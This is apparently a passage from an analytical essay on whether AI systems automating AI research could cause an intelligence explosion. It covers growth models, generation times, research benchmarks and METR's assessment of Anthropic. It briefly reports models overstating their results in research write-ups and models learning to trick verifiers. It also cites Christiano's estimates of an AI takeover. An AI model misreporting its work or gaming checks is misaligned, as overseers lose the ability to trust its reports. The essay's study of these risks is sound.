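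Eth and Davidson's report, published by the research organisation Forethought, is about AI systems that can do every task in AI research. The amplification and distillation loop is narrower because people choose its method in advance. A better model still gives the loop better training material, so there is feedback, but not necessarily of the same strength.

### Estimates of the returns

To find out which side of the line AI is on, Eth and Davidson ask how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. They call this number r, like the exponent in the growth equation, but it is a different quantity, equal to λ/β. Both numbers pass 1 when λ equals β. *Returns* is a less confusing name for the ratio.

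Past research by people gives some evidence, most of it from Epoch AI:

| Field | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, which is closest to modern AI, but even that figure relies on a count of people who had published in the field. They adjust it upwards because it leaves out improvements made after pre-training and gains that produce new abilities rather than reduce the compute needed for existing ones. Each adjustment could double the figure, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4.

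A large downward correction is needed because researchers made this progress while their computing power for experiments was growing fast, and a company with fixed hardware would lose that help. Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results show how little anyone knows about the size of the loss. Eth and Davidson point out that more efficient software also lets the same hardware run more experiments, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Allowing for fixed hardware, they put the returns at roughly 0.5 to 2 and conclude that one can't be confident whether software progress would accelerate by itself. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that it would at about 50%, leaving aside any human decision to slow it.

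I would not read too much into that threshold, because returns below 1 can still bring rapid progress for a while.

Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and returns are 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They consider that roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software and hardware combined. If returns are 3 and the first doubling again takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series, however many doublings it has, would fit into 81 days.

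### Cheaper AI researchers and more capable ones

These models measure AI labour in a single unit, so in them enough copies of a weak researcher can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

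Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of gain. *Capability* is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work a company gets from a unit of inference compute on the tasks AI can do. A better answer from the same compute counts as efficiency here, unlike in ordinary usage.

Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks so efficiently that they take almost no resources, and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, its total capacity can rise at most tenfold. In Tadepalli's main version, where more of one task can partly make up for less of another, the limit is about 370-fold. Either way, the limit rises only if AI can do more of the tasks, however efficient it becomes at those it already does.

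Capability gains alone are also not enough to keep progress compounding. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more kinds of work. Research capacity then cannot exceed the combined capacity of the human researchers and the AI labour already available.

In the model, a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating, with people and chips fixed, only if both

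λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

where σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. The condition on efficiency is the earlier contest between a growing workforce and harder ideas. The condition on capability says that the human bottleneck must loosen quickly enough, and it is easier to meet when σ is high.

Calibrated on recent data, the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating this share as a probability. The efficiency return is uncertain, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, doubling the total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the pace. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could limit progress more than either return.

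Distillation mostly improves efficiency, since it lets a company get the amplified model's answers with less computation. The loop adds capability only when it lets models do research tasks they couldn't do before. Tasks whose results are hard to check, such as choosing between research proposals, may stay with people the longest, and would then limit the pace of the whole process.

### Why the length of a round matters

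All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a model became slightly better at research every second. A company that trains a new model gets no benefit from it until the model can do some work. Ord shows that this delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

With r = 2, a starting capability of 1 and a suitable k, the growth equation reaches infinity after exactly one unit of time. Suppose instead that improvement arrives in rounds that each last one unit, and that each round adds A² to capability. Capability is then 2 after the first round, and 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the next four. It grows very fast but is still finite after any number of rounds.

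A singularity would need infinitely many rounds before some date, so the rounds would have to keep getting shorter. Ord calls the calendar time that one trip around the loop takes its *generation time*, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. Ord's theorem says that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

- The generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
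- Capability grows without bound as the rounds continue.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If capability has an upper bound, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that bound. But if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper bound, then for any given level, some round takes capability past it, and that round finishes before the total time has elapsed.

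Large gains per round cannot produce a singularity, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time, if the rounds stay too long. Suppose 90-day rounds multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The doubling time falls from 90 days to 45, 22.5 and 11.25, but there is no singularity because each round still takes 90 days.

A singularity also requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough. If the first round lasts 90 days, the second half as long, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity. But about 1,870 rounds would still fit into two years, and the last would take little more than an hour. For a government, this would be no different in practice from a true singularity.

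Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. In continuous equations, this requires an unusual formula. But if rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum length, it happens whenever the percentage gain per round keeps rising.

### Two years of rounds

Suppose each round multiplies capability by 1.5. If every round takes 90 days, eight fit into two years, and capability rises about 26-fold (1.5⁸). If the first round takes 90 days but each later round is 10% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 30 days, 14 rounds fit into the same two years, and capability rises about 292-fold (1.5¹⁴).

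| | Fixed 90-day rounds | 10% shorter each time, floor of 30 days | 10% shorter each time, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 rounds, 5-fold | 4 rounds, 5-fold | 4 rounds, 5-fold |
| Two years | 8 rounds, 26-fold | 14 rounds, 292-fold | 15 rounds, 438-fold |
| Three years | 12 rounds, 130-fold | 26 rounds, 38,000-fold | infinite by day 900 |

With no floor on round length, infinitely many rounds would take a total of 90 / (1 − 0.9) = 900 days, which meets the Zeno condition. Over two years, though, the company completes only one fewer round with the floor than without it. Most of the extra gain comes from shortening rounds from 90 days to about 30. Capability rises about 5-fold a year with 90-day rounds and about 139-fold with 30-day rounds, because three times as many rounds multiply together.

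All of this assumes that the gain per round stays the same, but in most of the published experiments it shrank. In the ReST-EM experiment, each later round added about 40% as much as the one before. If capability rose by 50% in the first round and each later percentage gain were 40% of the previous one, capability would stay below 2.05 times its starting level, no matter how many rounds were run or how short they were. The ReST-EM experiment used small models and a test score that cannot exceed 100%, so it is only a rough guide to what a leading company would find.

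A lack of good enough training data could also reduce the gains. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that developers now draw on human writing and expert demonstrations, which can no longer improve models once they surpass people. AI would then have to make better data than any that exists. The article predicts that this would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data.

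### What sets the shortest possible round

Amplification and distillation can take place in post-training, which follows pre-training. The largest companies could finish the sampling in the earlier example within an hour, so the number of chips may not limit how quickly they complete a round.

Steps that have to happen in order are harder to shorten, because extra chips mainly let a company run more attempts at a task side by side. A model writes each attempt one token at a time, so at an illustrative 100 tokens per second, an attempt of 20,000 tokens takes 200 seconds. If training needs 1,000 updates in a row, and each waits for fresh attempts, the round takes at least 2.3 days. If each attempt takes two hours, the minimum is 83 days. A company can avoid some of the waiting by training on attempts that a slightly older version of the model began, but longer tasks still raise the minimum.

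Pre-training takes longer. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Davidson estimated that a leading training run took about three months and that major releases came one to two years apart. A company can use a gain in training efficiency to shorten the run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can train an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time, provided that it can still divide the work among its chips. But it then gives up the better model it could have trained in the original time.

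Davidson estimates that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Including retraining raises the number to six, because one doubling goes into shortening the training run. Retraining causes a longer delay if AI research is automated suddenly, while training runs still take 100 days. In one version of Davidson's model, software then takes 16 months instead of five to reach infinity. The model treats retraining as continuous, so it sets no minimum length for a training run. If there were a minimum, Ord's theorem would rule out reaching infinity, but not a very large gain.

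Chips take the longest. Ord's example is that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips, would take decades. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AI researchers working at superhuman speed would still have to wait for experiments, and that nobody can speed up manufacturing arbitrarily.

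At the other extreme, an AI agent can take seconds to rewrite its own *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord expects gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

The feedback loops with the strongest returns tend to be slow. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, compared with 50% for software. A round of software improvement takes days or months, while new factories and manufacturing methods take years. A chip feedback loop could therefore accelerate for a long time and still give governments more warning than a software loop that soon levels off.

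### The course Ord expects

Ord thinks it plausible that each round multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor while the time per round falls towards a floor. Progress would then go through four phases. At first, growth is exponential, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential, though the growth rate rises more slowly towards the end of this phase. Once the time per round reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

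In the worked example, rounds reach their minimum length after about 618 days. Capability then grows at a constant 139-fold a year until something stops it.

Progress could continue up to the best performance that any intelligence could achieve, but Ord lists several limits that might stop it sooner. Today's kind of chip or neural network may have its own limits, training data may lack information about some fields, and the first system in the sequence may have faults that its successors inherit. AlphaGo Zero stopped improving while its search still found better moves than its network could learn. Genewein and colleagues also expect friction to turn growth into an S-curve long before any singularity, but they say nobody knows when that friction would begin to matter for AI research.

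### Why early measurements settle little

Ord warns that measurements taken over a limited period cannot show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on all later rounds. In the worked example, the company with a 30-day floor and the company with no floor have identical capability and generation times for the first 11 rounds, or about 20 months. Only the company with no floor will reach infinity, on day 900.

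Growth rates can keep rising without leading to a singularity. Suppose a company's models improve by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Under the simple growth equation, this would suggest an r above 1 and a singularity. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, capability grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite on every date. In Ord's view, an r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is evidence against it, but r can change as progress continues.

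Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. On the Elo scale, every extra 200 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about three, so a steady rise in rating is also exponential growth in the odds. Some measures can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. A system that gets 99% of tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but the system has only mastered that kind of task. Ord says the same could happen with time horizons, a popular measure of the length of tasks AI can complete.

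Measuring generation times directly would help show how many more rounds could fit into a year, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report them. In the worked example, all three companies have completed four rounds and made the same gain after one year. But the latest round took 90 days at one company and 66 at the other two, an early sign of how much their second years will differ.

Ord also warns that progress could be dangerous without accelerating indefinitely. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. A three-month lead over a rival would be equivalent to a lead of two and a half years at that pace. A law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress.

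## AI systems that do AI research, and how much they speed up progress

AI can make research ten times faster only if AI systems do research, which the model in the training loop does not do. People choose the problems, the verifier, the network and the algorithm, and the model supplies the answers it will learn from. Once the loop reaches a plateau, it stays there until somebody changes one of those choices. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, for example, more precise arithmetic raised the plateau, which extra rounds could not have done.

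In a wider loop, AI systems would make such changes themselves. If a model's scores stopped rising, one of these systems might find that the model had mastered its practice problems and write harder ones, or find that the model had learned to trick the verifier and write a stricter one. It might even spot the imprecise arithmetic. Each fix would raise the limit on what training could achieve. This loop could also level off if good fixes became too hard to find or too expensive to test. But a plateau in one method would no longer stop progress, so the pace would depend on how well AI systems do research.

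### Agents that train other models

PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can carry out the training steps of a round without a person. The agent receives a small open-weight model, a single graphics processor and ten hours, and its score depends on how much it improves the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives these results in the newsletter *Import AI 468*:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
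| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best in March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
| Locus, running on Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

Locus, software from the start-up Intology, organises a language model's work as a researcher. It raised Opus 5's score by 10.6 points, so almost a third of the rise since September 2025 came from software around the model. In a variant of the test without the ten-hour limit, Locus used more than 4,000 processor-hours and scored 51.6%, just above the human baseline. If the two versions of the test are comparable, 400 times as much computing power added about 7 points.

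An agent can do well on PostTrainBench by skilfully applying published methods that are better than its first attempt. A leading company that has reached a plateau has no such methods to look up. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents can run the training loop, at least for small models, but much weaker evidence that they can improve it.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

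*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a harder part of research, designing experiments and drawing conclusions, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so the model's own programming skill matters little. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. In December 2025, the best model probably needed three or four times as much compute as the best expert. Models' efficiency then doubled about every three months.

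If chips for experiments are the scarcest input to AI research, this skill matters more than fast programming. But the models didn't have to choose the eight questions themselves. In the *TASTE* experiment, models had to judge which research proposals were worth pursuing, and the best model did only a little better than guessing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) came closest to testing whether AI can raise the level at which progress plateaus. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully solve the task and had already seen the human method. That problem will recur, because every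 published method soon enters new models' training data.

In July, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) had reported a similar failure. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results.

Models did worse when they had more to decide for themselves. They beat experts at choosing experiments for a set question, recovered a small part of a human invention, and failed to satisfy experts with complete research projects. Model age explains some of this, since Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed Epoch AI's test. The samples are also tiny, at eight tasks, one method and two projects. The overstated write-ups may be the more lasting problem. If a company let agents decide which of their own findings to build on, false findings would enter the next round, just as wrong answers do when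 they pass a weak verifier.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its researchers find out how long each task takes a skilled person, give the same tasks to models, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call its *time horizon*. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original 2025 version of the measure combined three sets of tasks. Tasks in the easiest set took software developers between 1 and 30 seconds, while most experts could make some progress in eight hours on those in the hardest set.

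The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates up to February 2026, from which one can work out how quickly the horizon doubled:

| Model | Time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 3 months |

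In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and they were also improving at work that is hard to score.

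Progress on this measure sped up before AI systems were doing much research. Most of the fall in the doubling time had happened by August 2025, and a METR trial in the first half of that year found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The training of reasoning models, which began with o1, is a more likely cause of that early acceleration than AI systems improving their successors.

A model with a 27-hour horizon also can't necessarily take over 27 hours of a researcher's work, because it fails half its attempts at test tasks of that length, and ordinary research seldom has instructions as clear as theirs. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. At that rate, a model would complete a project of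 ten such steps only 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰) if nobody corrected its mistakes.

Naam compares time horizons at the stricter standard of 80% success. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. OpenAI's internal figure was about 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the earlier months. The tasks differ, and researchers may step in whenever helping is quicker than waiting, which would lower OpenAI's figure. Still, the twelvefold gap is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of independent research.

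### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Anthropic has published more figures than its rivals on how it uses AI in research. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October securities filing reported by the news site Infobae. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, up from eight times as much in the second quarter. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

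Even a speedup this large in coding might speed up research much less. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI makes that part 45 times as fast. The week's work now takes about 61% of a week, so the engineer gets through work only 1.6 times as fast. The gain is limited because the other 60%, which might include meetings, planning and waiting for experiments, takes as long as before.

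Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Naam notes that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Progress was greater on an engineering task with an exact measure of success. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic repeatedly asked new models to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast eleven months later.

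Staff surveys give the largest but least reliable estimates of AI's benefit. Anthropic's researchers put their gain from Mythos Preview at roughly fourfold. In October, users of the best internal model put theirs at around twelvefold, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A fourfold gain could mean that an engineer would be equally happy to have one hour to work with AI or four hours without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

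The controlled trials that should settle how much AI speeds up work have become difficult to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with METR's second trial, which began in August 2025. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the results probably left out those who expected to gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably measure the working time of people who ran several AI agents at once.

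### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure how much AI research and development had sped up across a whole company, Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined the company's internal benchmark scores, training compute and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of it.

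The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included the latest unreleased models.

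Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models might be less tuned to public benchmarks than its rivals'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also raised doubts because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

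METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

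Ideas for better algorithms, chips for training, chips for experiments, and data all limit how far research can speed up. METR found no evidence that any of these four would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October, or one every month or two. Ord wants companies to disclose this kind of evidence about generation time.

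In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

A doubling of speed does not reveal whether progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this in September 2026, by following a gain in algorithmic efficiency around the loop. More efficient algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

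(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The *return to research* can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both estimated to triple each year, so the estimated return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. This means that, in the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient.

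The third elasticity comes from Epoch AI's data on models' scores and training compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles, or about 0.065 points for each 1% increase. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by the same amount as a 1% increase in compute.

Almost nothing is known about the second elasticity, so they worked out how large it would have to be. Call it x, the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. The condition is

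1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each extra point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI brought engineers no benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and a fourfold benefit by 2026. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain spread evenly over those points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Multiplying the natural logarithm of that factor (0.087) by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

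Even a loop of that strength would speed up progress considerably. If a company permanently raises its research effort by 1%, its algorithms eventually become 1% more efficient, and the better models add another 0.56% to its research effort. That increase leads to a further 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If staff and chips kept growing at their usual rates, progress would settle at roughly 2.3 times the speed it would have without the feedback. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain its own acceleration.

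The result is very sensitive to its inputs, as one can see by changing them one at a time:

| Changed assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| AI doubles engineers' productivity, not quadruples it | 15% | 4% |
| Engineers' work is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

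Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold figure, a 2026 estimate, alongside the lower one. It would put the loop above the threshold, while the other two changes would put it far below. The fourfold gain is the weakest input because Cunningham and colleagues call it very likely an overestimate, and because it comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. They also note that labour is only part of research, so research effort tends to rise by less than engineers' productivity.

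The other two elasticities also have problems. OpenAI's rapidly growing use of AI for internal coding suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithms did not improve correspondingly faster, the return to research would be below 1. Some algorithmic improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so a company with a fixed supply of chips would gain less than 6.5 points from making its algorithms 2.72 times as efficient.

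An average over more than a year also doesn't show how strong the loop is now. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In the staff surveys, reported gains doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October, which also suggests that the gain per point is rising. That doubling would meet the 15% condition if the two models were less than about 4.5 points apart. But this calculation takes the surveys literally, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

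### The case for diminishing returns

In a September essay on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam expects very rapid progress but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. That equals a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale used by Cunningham and colleagues. Their formula gives about 0.19 if engineers' work is a third of research effort, so Naam's estimate is within the uncertainty of their calculation.

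Naam's case relies heavily on OpenAI's 15-minute horizon and the absence of fully autonomous research at Anthropic. Both are good evidence that the research process still depends on people. They are weaker evidence against a speed-up, because METR found that most of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI helping people. A tool that fails one short task in seven can still save a lot of time if someone is there to correct its mistakes.

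Naam also saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR's report has weakened that argument, at least for Anthropic. The evidence for acceleration relies partly on models Naam could not have known about. However, the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would mean almost no change.

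In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* considered the idea that a company could speed up research by running huge numbers of agents at once. Experiments suggest that extra agents solve many problems faster but add little on the hardest ones, and that the gains may level off. This is a serious objection to models that assume enough copies of one researcher can replace a better one. Tadepalli also rejects that assumption.

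A counterexample comes from mathematics, where many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But a swarm working on mathematics can use a proof checker to discard wrong attempts with very little compute. In AI research, when a million agents each propose a new way to train a model, the company still has to find out which proposals work. Naam accepts that AI will surpass people in fields where answers are easy to check, but doubts that this will carry over to other fields.

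The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also argue from diminishing returns. In Smith's summary, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress has required more research spending. They fit an economic model to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

The answer depends on whether AI adds to research effort faster than ideas get harder to find, so rising costs alone cannot settle it. Most past spending went on people and chips, at a time when AI contributed little to research. The rising costs do show how much AI has to offset, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it has so far offset only about half.

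### The case for a speed-up

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that AI research is a lot like mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same combination of persistence and broad knowledge as mathematics, and that its results can be checked in the same way. Once AI equals the best human researchers, each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop.

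*TasteVal* supports part of this, because models overtook experts within a year on research tasks where success could be measured. But Epoch AI's test also had a measurable result, the gain from a training method, and models achieved at most 15% of that gain. Measurable results are evidently not enough for rapid success, at least when each measurement requires an expensive experiment.

The 50-fold figure also describes labour rather than progress. If researchers spend half of a project thinking and programming and the other half waiting for training runs, doing the first half 50 times as fast makes the whole project only about twice as fast. *TasteVal* suggests that choosing experiments better would reduce the waiting, but Whitfill and Wu could not establish whether labour can replace experimental compute on the scale Patel has in mind.

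Christiano, who proposed the human-supervised version of the loop in the 2010s, was previously head of safety at the US government's main AI agency and is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way.

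In an interview with Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano said there was "maybe" a one in three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slowed development. He put the risk of losing control in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had changed his mind about how fast AI could progress because of its recent results in mathematics and computer science, and because of recent reports by METR and Anthropic on Anthropic's pace.

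His best argument is that the measured doubling already includes the effect of obstacles to progress. Ideas were already getting harder to find and chips were already scarce during the year in which Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, so subtracting diminishing returns from the doubling would count them twice. This rebuts the claim that such obstacles had prevented any acceleration so far. It does not show that they will stay equally weak, since a shortage of experimental compute could worsen as AI labour becomes more plentiful.

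Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. In August 2025, the median estimate from a group of experts was a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. A group of proven forecasters gave 8%. Anthropic's doubling is on a different measure, so it does not fulfil that prediction, but it makes these estimates look too low.

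The outcome to which Christiano gives a one-in-three chance requires much more than a doubling of the pace of progress. He told the Toronto audience that there was no quantitative model for the risk of a takeover, and that any number was a subjective opinion. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues cannot confirm or refute his forecast, because a loop with a strength of 0.56 would double the pace and then settle, while a stronger loop would also pass through a doubling before going faster. The pace in 2027 should help to distinguish the two cases. If Anthropic's progress stayed near twice the old rate while its models kept improving, that would support Naam's view. If it reached four or five times the old rate without faster growth in staff or chips, the loop would probably be close to sustaining itself, or already past that point.

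## What governments and the public can see of unreleased models

Anyone watching for that change in 2027 would need to know about unreleased models. METR could estimate Anthropic's pace because the company gave it inside access. Without such access, outsiders have to judge progress mainly by the models they can use.

Publicly released models lag behind the ones inside the companies. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in May 2026, cites METR's estimate that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. The lead can be longer for individual models, as with GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it in 2023.

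A two-month lead hides more when models improve faster. In the earlier example, where each round multiplies capability by 1.5, a company with 90-day rounds and a two-month lead has an unreleased model 1.3 times as capable as its public one. With 30-day rounds, the unreleased model is 2.3 times as capable. A six-month lead would raise these factors to 2.3 and 12, respectively. So the gap in capability can widen while the gap in months stays the same. If a company finished a series of rounds before preparing a release, the gap in months would grow too.

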